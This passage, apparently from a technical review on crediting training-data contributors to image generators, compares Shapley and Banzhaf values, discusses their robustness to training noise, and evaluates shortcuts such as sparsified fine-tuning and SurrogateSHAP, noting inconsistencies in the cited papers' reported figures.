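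Their results also give a reason not to extrapolate from small datasets. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, the share of generated images that were unsafe was 26.2%, up from 20.6%. The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. Likewise, an artist who has a large effect on a model fine-tuned on 5,000 paintings could have very little effect on one trained on millions, even if both training sets contain the same works by that artist.

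## Does the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf change the result?

The choice can change the result. Shapley and Banzhaf values average the same marginal contributions but give different weights to small, medium and large training sets. The two values are equal if a player's average contribution is the same at every subset size, but they can differ otherwise.

### Weight by subset size

In the ArtBench experiments, each of the 258 artists can join subsets of 0 to 257 others. The Shapley value gives all 258 subset sizes the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on sizes near 129, with a standard deviation of 8.

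| Other artists in the subset | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 5% | practically zero |
| 113 to 144 | 12% | 95% |
| 245 to 257 | 5% | practically zero |

The Banzhaf value therefore measures an artist's effect on a model trained on roughly 2,500 paintings. The Shapley value also includes the effect on models trained on a few dozen paintings and on models trained on nearly all 5,000.

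The smallest subsets matter most for a generator trained from scratch, because the first player's data turns a model that produces only noise into one that makes pictures. Suppose there are 20 players, and the utility is 0 before training and 6 with any one player's data, then rises evenly to 10 with all 20. Each player's Shapley value is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from that first jump, although any other player's data would have had the same effect. Each player's Banzhaf value is 0.21, and almost none of it comes from the jump.

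In this example the jump raises everyone's Shapley value equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It would affect the ranking if some players' data made a better starting point. A large, varied collection would then rank higher under Shapley than under Banzhaf, and a collection that a small model copies well might too. The effect is probably weaker in fine-tuning, where the base model can already make pictures. These are inferences from the two values' weights, and testing them would require comparing the values on real generators.

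### When the rankings differ

Two players, i and j, can be compared by adding each to the same subset of other players and subtracting the utility with j from the utility with i. Let Δₛ be the average of this difference over all subsets of size s. If Δₛ is positive, i is on average the better addition to subsets of that size.

A formula from Wang and Jia gives the gap between two players' credits under any semivalue. For the Shapley value, it simplifies to the plain average of the differences:

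φᵢ − φⱼ = (Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ₋₂) / (n − 1)

For the Banzhaf value, it weights each size by the number of subsets:

βᵢ − βⱼ = Σₛ binom(n − 2, s) Δₛ / 2ⁿ⁻²

With three players, both formulas give a gap of (Δ₀ + Δ₁)/2, so the two values always rank three players the same way. In the three-image game, for example, A leads C by 1 under both.

With four players, the Shapley gap is (Δ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂)/3 and the Banzhaf gap is (Δ₀ + 2Δ₁ + Δ₂)/4. That small difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose four artists, A to D, produce these utilities:

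| Training data | Utility |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| B, C or D | 1 |
| AB, AC or AD | 5 |
| BC or BD | 7 |
| CD | 2 |
| any three | 8 |
| all four | 10 |

Averaging each artist's marginal contributions at each size gives:

| Artist | To nothing | To one other | To two others | To all three others | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
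| B | 1 | 4.33 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| C or D | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

A ranks first under Shapley and B ranks first under Banzhaf. A is by far the most useful artist alone, while B is unremarkable alone but combines well with C or D. Here Δ₀ is 3, Δ₁ is −2 and Δ₂ is 0. The Banzhaf value gives Δ₁ a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3, which is enough to put B ahead.

Both rankings are reasonable. Removing any one artist from the full model lowers its utility by 2, so this comparison can't show which ranking is better. The choice depends on how much weight to give the advantage A has when there is no other data.

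If one player is a better addition than another at every training set size, every semivalue ranks that player higher. Shapley and Banzhaf can rank the two players in opposite orders only if the better addition changes as the training set grows. With many players, the two values can then disagree widely. Suppose adding one of the 258 artists is worth 3 points more than adding another in subsets of up to 99 others, and 1 point less in larger subsets. The first artist leads by 0.56 points under Shapley and trails by 1 point under Banzhaf.

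### The case for Banzhaf when training is noisy

Wang and Jia's main argument for the Banzhaf value is that its rankings better withstand errors in the utilities. They consider pairs of players in which one is the better addition by at least τ at every subset size. Their safety margin is the smallest total error that could reverse the ranking of such a pair, where total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors in all 2ⁿ utilities.

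Relative to leave-one-out, the safety margins are:

| Method | Relative safety margin | With 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | (n − 1) / √(Σₛ 1/binom(n − 2, s)) | 13 |
| Banzhaf | 2^(n/2 − 1) | 512 |

Wang and Jia's ratios are correct, but their absolute margins are all too large by a factor of √2 because their proof includes only one of the two utilities in each comparison.

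Errors do the most damage in the utilities with the most weight. Under leave-one-out, the gap between two players depends on only two utilities, so small errors in those two can reverse the players' order. The Shapley value uses every subset but gives a lot of weight to each of some very small and very large ones. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so no single utility matters much. Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value.

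The figure of 512 overstates the Banzhaf value's tolerance for error, because the total error also grows with the number of subsets. Suppose one of 20 players is better than another by exactly 1 point at every subset size. In the worst case, a root-mean-square error of 0.35 points per utility is enough to reverse their Banzhaf ranking, compared with 0.009 for Shapley and 0.0007 for leave-one-out. As the number of players grows, the Banzhaf figure stays at 0.35 while the other two shrink.

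The theorem applies only to pairs that all semivalues would rank the same way without noise. This excludes pairs like A and B in the four-artist game, where the lead depends on subset size. The theorem also assumes the worst possible pattern of errors, and random variation between training runs is unlikely to be as damaging.

Wang and Jia also tested the values with real training noise. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of them mislabelled, and sampled 50,000 subsets for each value. They trained a small classifier on each subset five times with different random seeds, which gave five sets of credits. For 20 of the photographs, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf, but only 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out, which means the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were almost entirely noise.

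The benefit was much smaller when they used the credits to improve training. On 13 datasets, they trained classifiers that saw high-value examples more often. The Banzhaf credits gave or tied for the best accuracy on 11 of them, but their average lead over the Shapley credits was only 0.8 percentage points. At finding mislabelled examples, Banzhaf came first on 6 of the 13.

### How much of the difference comes from the estimators?

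Wang and Jia acknowledge that their stability results depend partly on how they estimated each value. They used sample reuse for Banzhaf and permutation sampling for Shapley. With 2,000 photographs, 50,000 subsets cover only about 25 random orders, so each Shapley value averaged about 25 noisy differences. Each Banzhaf value compared the average performance of about 25,000 models with the average of another 25,000.

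KernelSHAP would have been a fairer comparison, because it also reuses every model. If all models have independent training noise of the same size, it is possible to calculate how noisy the gap between two players' Shapley values is, relative to the Banzhaf gap from the same number of models:

| Players | Shapley by KernelSHAP | Shapley by permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
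| 258 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 2,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times |

These figures leave out the error from sampling only some of the subsets. They suggest that most of the instability in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from permutation sampling, not from the Shapley value itself. The large Shapley studies of image generators use KernelSHAP or fit a function to the utilities, so training noise should affect them less than Wang and Jia's results imply.

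The safety margins, which differ by a factor of 39 for 20 players, may not reflect the KernelSHAP results because they assume one utility measurement for every subset. The Shapley value then relies heavily on a few very small and very large subsets, each measured only once. KernelSHAP samples those subsets repeatedly, and if the researcher trains a new model each time, much of the noise averages out.

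The five runs in the CIFAR-10 experiment also used the same subsets, so any error from the choice of subsets was the same in every run. The rankings therefore look more consistent than they would if each run had drawn its own subsets, and 0.856 is probably too high as a measure of how well a Banzhaf ranking repeats.

The mislabelling results fit this explanation. Wang and Jia used 100,000 subsets per value on every dataset, so permutation sampling used more random orders on the smaller ones. Banzhaf beat Shapley on all four datasets with 500 or more examples. On the nine datasets with 200 examples, each did better on four and they tied on one.

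In one experiment, Wang and Jia avoided estimation error by calculating exact values for ten synthetic data points, then added random noise to the utilities. The Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable, as Li and Yu note in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023). With ten data points, the safety-margin formulas imply that independent noise affects the gap between two exact Shapley values 2.7 times as much as the gap between two Banzhaf values. Banzhaf is therefore more stable even without estimation error, but the advantage is probably modest for studies that use an efficient Shapley estimator.

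### Other ways to weight the sizes

Li and Yu studied weighted Banzhaf values, which include each of the other players independently with a fixed probability w instead of the Banzhaf value's 1/2.

They found that the most robust choice of w depends on how the noise varies between subsets. In their mathematical model, the noise in a utility is the product of one random factor per player. Each factor has variance σ₁₁ when the player is absent and σ₂₂ when the player is present, with covariance σ₁₂ between the two cases. The most robust semivalue is then the weighted Banzhaf value with

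w = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

Here, "most robust" means that the credits have the least worst-case uncertainty, as measured by entropy. If σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ are equal, w = 0.5, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If σ₁₁ is 1.5, σ₂₂ is 0.5 and σ₁₂ is 0, each added player cuts the variance of the noise to a third. The formula then gives w = 0.75, which puts more weight on larger subsets, where the utilities are more reliable. Swapping the two variances gives w = 0.25.

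Li and Yu fitted this model to real training noise on two datasets with ten training examples each. The best values of w were 0.53 in both cases, so the ordinary Banzhaf value was close to the best choice. On larger datasets, it often wasn't. They calculated credits for 1,000 or 2,000 examples from each of 20 datasets, using ten random seeds, and tried 21 values of w:

| Method | Average rank correlation between seeds | Datasets where it was the most stable |
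|---|---|---|
| Best weighted Banzhaf | 0.90 | 20 |
| Ordinary Banzhaf | 0.81 | 1 (where the best w was 0.5) |
| Shapley | 0.15 | 0 |

The comparison favours the weighted values, because Li and Yu chose the best w separately for each dataset after seeing the results. The best w ranged from 0 to 0.85, so no single w would have done as well across the datasets. The low Shapley figure has the same problem as before, because they also estimated it by permutation sampling.

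A stable ranking may not be a useful one. On the 2dplanes dataset, the most stable choice of w was 0.8, but 0.05 was best for finding mislabelled examples. Across the 20 datasets, 0.05 was best for this task on 13, and the ordinary Banzhaf value was best on only one. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best for every dataset or every purpose.

Such low values of w worked well, which supports Kwon and Zou's recommendation to favour small subsets when looking for labelling errors. In Li and Yu's tests, a version of Beta Shapley that strongly favours small subsets was better than the ordinary Banzhaf value at finding mislabelled examples on 7 of the 20 datasets, but its ranking was less stable on 19 of the 20.

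Kwon and Zou's theory concerns a different kind of noise. It treats the other training examples as a random sample, and the noise is how much one example's marginal contribution would change with a different sample. In their simulations, this variation increasingly hides the example's effect as subsets grow. It matters less when the training collection is fixed, because the main source of noise is then the training itself. Wang and Jia point out that Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley only with deterministic training, so those tests provide little evidence about how well it handles noise from training.

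### Do the credits need to add up?

Efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the full utility, matters little when only the ranking counts, and Kwon and Zou write that it "might not be sensible nor verifiable in practice". But Lin and colleagues want efficiency when credits determine payments, and Lu and colleagues choose the Shapley value with fair compensation in mind.

Suppose a company pays one dollar per point of credit. In the four-artist game, the model's utility is 10 and the Shapley payments add up to $10, but the Banzhaf payments add up to $11.25. In the earlier example with 20 players, the utility is also 10, but the Banzhaf payments add up to $4.21, because the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to the first jump in quality. The shortfall can be much larger when many players supply near-duplicates.

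The company could instead set aside a fixed amount and divide it in proportion to the credits. In the four-artist game, this gives:

| Artist | Shapley | Rescaled Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3.17 | $2.89 |
| B | $2.83 | $3.11 |
| C | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| D | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Both columns now add up to $10, and the only difference is how much A and B receive. So efficiency is a weak reason to prefer Shapley for a single payment based on a single utility. It is a better reason when a company pays royalties separately for each picture, because rescaled Banzhaf values are no longer linear.

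Rescaling can also fail completely. Suppose each of three artists alone gives a utility of 5, any two together give 2, and all three give 3, perhaps because their styles clash. Each artist's Banzhaf value is then zero, so there is nothing to rescale, while each artist's Shapley value is 1.

Switching to another semivalue wouldn't help, because the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. Kwon and Zou prove more generally that no two semivalues assign values with the same total for every utility function.

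### The LDS favours Banzhaf at one half

In the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the prediction for a subset is the sum of its players' credits. If every subset counts equally, the additive predictions with the least squared error are the summed Banzhaf values plus a constant. Wang and Jia credit this result to a 1992 paper by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman.

The KernelSHAP regression, which gives the Shapley values, puts much more weight on very small and very large subsets than on medium-sized ones. Shapley and Banzhaf values therefore each predict best, by their own measure of error, on the subsets that their regression weights most.

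When every subset in the LDS test has exactly n/2 players, the additive prediction with the least squared error separates two players by Δₛ at s = n/2 − 1. The Banzhaf gap weights Δₛ most heavily around that same size. With 258 artists, its weights centre on subsets of 128 other artists, with a standard deviation of 8, while the Shapley gap averages Δₛ equally over all sizes from 0 to 256. The LDS at α = 0.5 should therefore tend to score exact Banzhaf values higher than exact Shapley values, though not always, because it measures rank correlation instead of squared error. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither Wang and Jia nor Lin and colleagues state it.

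The four-artist game shows how large the effect can be. Testing the exact credits on single artists and on pairs gives:

| Subsets in the test | LDS of exact Shapley values | LDS of exact Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| single artists (α = 0.25) | 82% | 27% |
| pairs (α = 0.5) | 0% | 64% |

The LDS is undefined at α = 0.75 because all subsets of three artists have the same utility. At α = 0.5, where the subsets are pairs, the Shapley values have no predictive power even though they are exact. The Banzhaf values predict much better than the Shapley values for pairs, but much worse for single artists.

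With real generators and hundreds of players, the difference would probably be less extreme. But if a researcher switched from Shapley to Banzhaf and the LDS at α = 0.5 rose, they couldn't conclude that the new credits were fairer or more accurate, because the credits might only suit the test better. Reporting the LDS at several subset sizes, as Lin and colleagues do, makes this easier to detect.

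### Missing comparisons on image generators

Lin et al. and Lu et al. estimate Shapley values for image generators but don't report Banzhaf values for the same models. The evidence on how the choice affects rankings comes mainly from classifiers, usually with single training examples as players, so it doesn't show how often the choice would change an artist's rank.

*DUPRE* (2025), a data valuation paper, predicts the utilities of subsets to avoid training on all of them. It estimated both Shapley and Banzhaf values for CIFAR-10 data divided among eight owners. Its best Banzhaf estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual values, but a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.70. Even very accurate estimates can put players in the wrong order when the true values are close together. Shapley and Banzhaf rankings could therefore differ because of small estimation errors rather than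 a real disagreement between the values.

The easiest place to make the comparison is in the royalty studies with four painters or four brands. Four is the smallest number of players for which the rankings can differ, and the 16 utilities needed for exact Shapley values are also enough for exact Banzhaf values. With four players, the gap between two players changes by

(Δ₀ − 2Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 12

when a researcher switches from Banzhaf to Shapley. If two painters' credits differ by more than this, the choice between the values can't reverse their order. For larger groups, the researcher can estimate both values from one set of trained models, and repeat some of the training runs to check whether any change in ranking is larger than the noise.

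## Can the values be estimated without full retraining?

Estimating either value for an image generator takes hundreds of utilities, and training a model for each one can take months on a single machine. Researchers have tried shortening each training run, predicting utilities without training on the subsets, and estimating only what would happen if one player's data were missing. Estimating Shapley or Banzhaf values requires a utility for every sampled subset, so methods that estimate a single removal approximate leave-one-out instead.

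### Sparsified fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues replace each training run with a much shorter one that starts from the finished model:

1. Train the full model on every player's data.
2. Prune it by deleting the parameters closest to zero.
3. Fine-tune the pruned model on all the data until it makes good images again.
4. For each sampled subset, copy the pruned model and fine-tune the copy on that subset alone.
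5. Generate images with the copy, measure the utility and pass it to KernelSHAP.

Pruning reduced the CIFAR-20 model from 35.7 million parameters to 19.8 million and the celebrity model from 274 million to 70.9 million. On ArtBench, where they trained only LoRA parameters, it reduced those from 5.1 million to 2.6 million. The fine-tuning in step 4 lasted 1,000 steps for CIFAR-20, 500 for the celebrity faces and 200 for ArtBench. Each subset then took this many minutes, including image generation:

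| | CIFAR-20 | Celebrity faces | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98 | 240 | 197 |
| Fine-tuning without pruning | 25 | 45 | 11 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 18 | 23 | 11 |
| Speed-up over retraining | 5.3 times | 10.4 times | 18.6 times |

Most of the time saved comes from the short fine-tuning. Pruning halves the remaining time for the celebrity faces but saves almost no time on ArtBench. On CIFAR-20, generating images takes 14 of the 18 minutes, so shortening the training further would hardly help.

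The weakness of this approach is that every copy starts from a model that has already learned from the excluded players. Fine-tuning on the subset stops reinforcing that learning but doesn't necessarily erase it. Lin and colleagues prove that with enough steps, the ℓ₂ error in exact Shapley values is at most 2√n × C, where C is the expected value of the largest gap across all subsets between the utilities of the best pruned model and the best full one. For 258 artists, the bound is about 32C. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, so that training reaches the same result from any starting point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so traces of the excluded data could remain however long the fine-tuning lasts.

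Pruning seems to help with this problem. Across 100 CIFAR-20 subsets, the FID between images from the shortcut and images from a retrained model averaged 25.5 with pruning and 43.1 without (lower means closer). The comparison also included two methods designed to make a model forget data. One of them, gradient ascent, adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the excluded images. It badly damaged the generated images, which led to an FID of 145 without pruning and 186 with it.

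### How close does it come to retraining?

Lin and colleagues report a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 61.5% for CIFAR-20, 26.3% for the celebrity faces and 61.4% for ArtBench, measured on held-out subsets containing half the players. The best competing methods scored 30.7% for CIFAR-20 (leave-one-out), 21.7% for the faces (pixel similarity) and 24.9% for ArtBench (the average aesthetic score of each artist's own paintings).

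The ArtBench figure is doubtful. Two of the paper's tables report 61.4% for sparsified fine-tuning, but two others report 61.4% for fine-tuning without pruning and 51.6% for the sparsified version. The lower figure is more plausible, because Shapley values from full retraining scored 52.3% with the same number of subsets. Sparsified fine-tuning clearly beats the competing methods with either figure.

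Each sparsified run is less informative than a retrained model. With 100 CIFAR-20 subsets, sparsified runs gave an LDS of −5.4%, compared with 48.8% for retraining. But 500 sparsified runs take slightly less time than retraining 100 models and raise the LDS to 61.5%, so sparsification gives better estimates for about the same computation. The low score for the celebrity faces is mostly not due to sparsification, because retraining did little better.

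Lin and colleagues tested their estimates by removing the 40% of players with the most credit and retraining. The CIFAR-20 Inception Score fell by 23.2%, compared with 17.3% when they used leave-one-out to choose the players. The diversity of the celebrity faces fell by 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for pixel similarity. On ArtBench, the aesthetic score fell by 1.9%, compared with 1.3% when they removed the artists whose paintings had the highest average aesthetic scores. That difference of 0.6 percentage points is weak evidence when the utility is based on the best few of 50 paintings.

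### Shapley and Banzhaf from the same generators

Lin and colleagues do report Banzhaf values for these models, in an appendix, so a direct comparison on image generators exists after all. These are the LDS results on subsets with half the players:

| | Shapley, retraining | Banzhaf, retraining | Shapley, sparsified | Banzhaf, sparsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 70.6% | 37.1% | 61.5% | 22.6% |
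| Celebrity faces | 28.6% | 6.8% | 26.3% | 6.8% |
| ArtBench | 52.3% | 16.2% | 51.6% | 15.5% |

The two Banzhaf results for the celebrity faces are identical at every subset size, including their margins of error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. Shapley still does much better in the other rows.

This result is surprising, because the algebra suggests that exact Banzhaf values should usually do better on subsets of this size. Estimation error probably explains it. Coin tosses produce subsets that all contain about half the players, so their utilities differ less and training noise hides more of each player's effect. Sampling error also contributes. If the Banzhaf estimates for the 258 artists came from sample reuse, 1,000 subsets would leave a squared error of about a quarter of the squared credits, even for a purely additive utility without noise. These results suggest that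 Shapley estimates can be more useful when a researcher can evaluate only a few hundred to a thousand subsets, but they don't show that exact Shapley values predict better. Wang and Jia's classifier experiments, which favoured Banzhaf, used 50,000 or more subsets.

### SurrogateSHAP

Lu and colleagues avoid training on subsets altogether. Their method, SurrogateSHAP, requires captions that name the contributor, as their ArtBench captions do. To estimate the utility of a subset containing Monet and Van Gogh, they take the finished full model and ask it only for Monets and Van Goghs. Each prompt appears in proportion to its share of the subset's training images. They then score the resulting batch as if it came from a model trained on those two artists alone:

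v̂(S) = F( Σ_y π_S(y) × p(image | y) )

Here p(image | y) is the full model's distribution of images for prompt y, π_S(y) is that prompt's share of the training images in S, and F is the score, such as FID.

SurrogateSHAP calculates v̂ for 600 to 800 subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. The fitted function is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones. It predicts a subset's utility from the list of players in it, and the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates the function's Shapley values exactly. Witter and colleagues use trees in a similar way but then correct for the trees' errors, which SurrogateSHAP doesn't do.

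Trees can represent joint effects between players, which seem to be strong in image generators. On CIFAR-20, the trees' squared error in predicting the Inception Score of unseen subsets was less than a quarter of a linear function's. In a synthetic ten-player game with strong joint effects, the relative error was 0.010 with trees and 0.085 with KernelSHAP, though both used 512 utilities, a large sample for a game with only 1,024 subsets. When the synthetic utility was purely additive, KernelSHAP was essentially exact and more accurate than the trees.

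The credits add up to the trees' prediction for the full set minus their prediction for the empty set. But the empty set has no prompts, so the formula doesn't define its utility and the trees have to extrapolate. If a company paid contributors according to these credits, the total payment would depend partly on that extrapolation.

SurrogateSHAP took about 11 minutes per subset on CIFAR-20, 11 on ArtBench and 35 on the fashion photographs, which is roughly 22, 12 and 3 times as fast as training. Nearly all of that time goes into generating images, and a researcher could probably reduce it. Since one model generates the images for every subset, the researcher could generate 10,240 images of each CIFAR-20 class once, in under four hours total, and mix them in different proportions for all 600 subsets.

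### What the substitute leaves out

SurrogateSHAP assumes, for example, that the full model's images for a Van Gogh prompt look similar to those from a model trained on Van Gogh and any selection of the other artists. It therefore can't detect how training on one artist's paintings affects the images generated for another artist's prompts.

This is easiest to see with the utility that Lu and colleagues use for ArtBench, the mean aesthetic score. If artist i has mᵢ training paintings and the full model's pictures under that artist's name have an average score of aᵢ, the formula reduces to

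v̂(S) = Σ_{i ∈ S} mᵢaᵢ / Σ_{i ∈ S} mᵢ

The estimated utility is a weighted average of the artists' scores. Adding an artist raises it only if pictures under that artist's name score above the average for the artists already present.

Suppose Monet and Picasso have equal numbers of paintings, and the base model scores 3 without either. In the full model, Monet prompts score 7 and Picasso prompts score 5. Suppose also that the Picasso prompts owe one of those points to colours that the model learned from Monet:

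| Training data | Utility after retraining | SurrogateSHAP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3 | 3 |
| Monet | 7 | 7 |
| Picasso | 4 | 5 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

With retraining, Monet's Shapley value is 3 and Picasso's is 0. With the estimates, Monet's is 2.5 and Picasso's is 0.5, because colours the model learned from Monet count towards Picasso's value.

The same limitation rules out some uses. In the ArtBench experiment by Lin and colleagues, every painting had the same caption, "a Post-Impressionist painting". SurrogateSHAP would give every subset the same utility there, apart from random variation between batches, because no prompt belongs to a particular artist.

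Lu and colleagues bound the error in terms of how much the pictures change. They generate two pictures from the same noise and prompt, one with the full model and one with a model trained on the subset, and measure the distance between the pictures' features. Suppose the root-mean-square distance is at most ε for every subset and prompt, and that moving the features by one unit changes the utility by at most L. Then

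|v(S) − v̂(S)| ≤ L × ε

The proof pairs the two models' images by their starting noise. If paired images are close, so are the two distributions, and a utility that changes gradually can't differ much between them. An error of up to Lε in every utility can shift each Shapley value by up to 2Lε, since each value is a weighted average of differences between two utilities.

The bound is correct, but its usefulness depends on an assumption that must hold for every subset, including models trained on a single artist, which may simply copy the paintings. This assumption is much stronger than the claim that removing one artist barely changes the others' pictures. FID also meets the condition on L only locally, when the features change little.

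### Does the full model draw what a smaller one would?

To test the assumption, Lu and colleagues trained models on 100 subsets of varying size for each dataset and compared them with the full model's substitute images. This table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in utility as a fraction of the range, with a second training run on the same subsets for comparison:

| | Second training run | SurrogateSHAP | Sparsified fine-tuning |
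|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.150 |
| ArtBench | 0.082 | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-Product | 0.116 | 0.265 | 0.296 |

On CIFAR-20, the substitute is almost as close to a trained model as a second training run would be. On the fashion photographs, its error is more than twice that of a second run and only slightly smaller than that of sparsified fine-tuning.

The rank correlation between estimated and trained utilities was also much higher on CIFAR-20 (0.98 for FID and 0.94 for Inception Score) than on ArtBench (0.59 for the aesthetic score) or the fashion photographs (0.50 for diversity). The CIFAR-20 figures probably overstate how well the method works. A model that generates only two classes will have a far worse FID than one that generates 18, so counting the classes in each subset might predict much of the ranking.

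The individual pictures are also a reason for caution. On CIFAR-20, the structural similarity between pictures from the two models had a median of 0.785, but a quarter of the values were 0.39 or lower. If these percentiles are correct, the assumption holds well for most subsets and badly for some. However, they are incompatible with the reported mean of 0.779, because values with those percentiles could average at most about 0.74.

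The errors grow where the theory predicts. One of the fashion utilities, LPIPS, uses a neural network to measure how different generated photographs look from training ones. For LPIPS, the correlation between the error in a subset's utility and the change in its pictures was 0.90. A researcher could therefore train on a few subsets and compare the pictures to check whether SurrogateSHAP is suitable before relying on it.

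### Results on held-out subsets

Lu and colleagues report these LDS results for subsets with half the players:

| Utility | SurrogateSHAP | Sparsified fine-tuning | Leave-one-out | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 79.7% | 40.0% | 48.3% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-20, FID | 51.2% | −14.1% | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| ArtBench, mean aesthetic score | 39.0% | 18.9% | −0.2% | 6.9% |
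| Fashion-Product, diversity | 32.4% | 20.3% | −3.9% | 19.4% |
| Fashion-Product, LPIPS | 42.6% | 18.6% | −1.5% | 22.3% |

The paper's text gives 44.1% for ArtBench, but its table gives 39.0%. SurrogateSHAP also came first in eight of the ten comparisons on subsets with a quarter or three-quarters of the players. Leave-one-out beat it by 34.3% to 23.6% for FID on the larger subsets, which are closer to the full set from which leave-one-out removes a single player. In the other exception, SurrogateSHAP trailed by about one point for LPIPS, well within the margin of error.

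Two features of the test favour SurrogateSHAP. Some of the variation between held-out subsets comes from the choice of prompts, which SurrogateSHAP reproduces exactly. It also fits trees to its estimated utilities, and when Lu and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to the same utilities instead, the LDS was clearly lower. They used KernelSHAP for sparsified fine-tuning, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from the estimator. Fitting trees to the utilities from sparsified fine-tuning would show how much.

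### Why the two papers disagree

Sparsified fine-tuning scores 61.4% on ArtBench in one paper and 18.9% in the other. All four authors of the first paper also worked on the second, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The experiments themselves are very different:

| | Lin and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | LoRA | full fine-tuning |
| Caption | the same for every painting | names the artist |
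| Utility | 90th percentile of 50 aesthetic scores | mean of 150 aesthetic scores |
| Subsets used for the estimate | 1,000 | 700 |
| LDS of sparsified fine-tuning | 61.4% (or 51.6%) | 18.9% |

Any of these changes could affect the score. The captions may matter most, because adding an artist in the second experiment also adds new prompts. The second paper's parameter counts for the pruned model are also puzzling. They fall from 5.1 million to 2.6 million, the same as for the LoRA version in the first paper, but a fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion has hundreds of millions. If those counts are right, the shortcut used one kind of training to approximate another.

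On CIFAR-20, the LDS for Inception Score also changed between the two papers, falling from 61.5% to 40.0% for sparsified fine-tuning and rising from 30.7% to 48.3% for leave-one-out. The first paper used a model that takes no prompt, and the second used a smaller one that takes a class label and trains for longer. A method's LDS in one paper is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in the other. The second paper is good evidence that SurrogateSHAP does better when captions identify the contributors. Without such captions, sparsified fine-tuning still works, but SurrogateSHAP does not.

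### Removal tests and the hospital audit

When Lu and colleagues removed the two CIFAR-20 classes with the highest SurrogateSHAP credit and retrained, FID rose by 31.7%. Removing the top two classes by leave-one-out raised it by 17.5%. On ArtBench, removing the top fifth of the artists lowered the aesthetic score by 7.7%, compared with 3.3% for the next-best method, and removing the bottom fifth raised it by 3.6%. This is better evidence than the small ArtBench differences in the earlier paper, because removing the top and bottom of the ranking had opposite effects.

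The Inception Score results are harder to interpret:

| Share of classes removed | Highest credit removed | Lowest credit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (one class) | −20.9% | −19.8% |
| 10% | −26.6% | −17.2% |
| 20% | −31.1% | −12.9% |
| 40% | −40.0% | −9.4% |

Removing one low-credit class appears to do twice as much damage as removing eight. A likely explanation is that the original model scored about 20% higher than the retrained ones for some reason other than its data. Any such offset affects both columns, so the gap between them is more informative. The gap is only one percentage point when one class is missing but more than 30 points when eight are. The ranking therefore separates groups of important and unimportant classes well, but this test gives little evidence about the highest-ranked class.

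The hospital audit is the most practical demonstration. As described earlier, removing the hospital with the highest credit almost eliminated an unwanted correlation between signs of sex and signs of melanoma in generated skin images. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 9,922 images, then estimated the correlation for 100 subsets of the ten hospitals, using 256 generated images per subset. The classifier that judged the images for melanoma was fairly accurate, with an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The one that judged them for sex was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.75.

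Images from the top-ranked hospital often showed body hair, which is more common in male patients and is dark, like a melanoma. The hair is a plausible cause of the problem, and it explains why the hospital's labels didn't reveal it. Mixing these images with hairless ones from another hospital can create a correlation in the combined output even if neither hospital's labels contain one.

The audit is only modestly precise. With 256 images, random variation alone gives each measured correlation a standard error of about 0.06, compared with a total effect of 0.21. The reported correlation after removing the hospital is 0.0005, with a p-value of 0.00039. Those numbers can't both be right, because a correlation that small would need about 50 million images to reach that p-value. The fall from 0.21 is still large, but some of it may occur because the model is no longer asked for that hospital's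 images, rather than because removing its data changes the other hospitals' images.

### Values within one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal, Song and Jia, 2024), also avoids retraining by valuing data within the single run that produced the model. Lu and colleagues describe it as a gradient-based method designed for individual data points that doesn't extend naturally to contributors with many images.

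Retraining on subsets shows what the training procedure would have produced from other data, whereas an in-run value measures how each example helped or harmed the model during its actual training run. If the model is trained on one lighthouse photograph before its near-copy, it may learn most of what both contain from the first. The first could then receive more in-run credit, even though the two are interchangeable when whole training runs are compared. In-run values suit a developer who wants to know what happened during training, but an artist asking what the model would have been like without certain paintings needs the comparison between runs. Testing whether the two kinds of value agree would require retraining.

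### Making the model forget one group

GUDA, by Murata and colleagues, estimates the effect of leaving out one whole group, such as an artistic style. It uses machine unlearning, which fine-tunes a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The training program shows the model noisy versions of the group's images, but changes the noise it should estimate so that the result leads towards similar images from other groups. A second term in the loss keeps the model's estimates for the remaining data close to the original ones. The group's credit for a generated picture is

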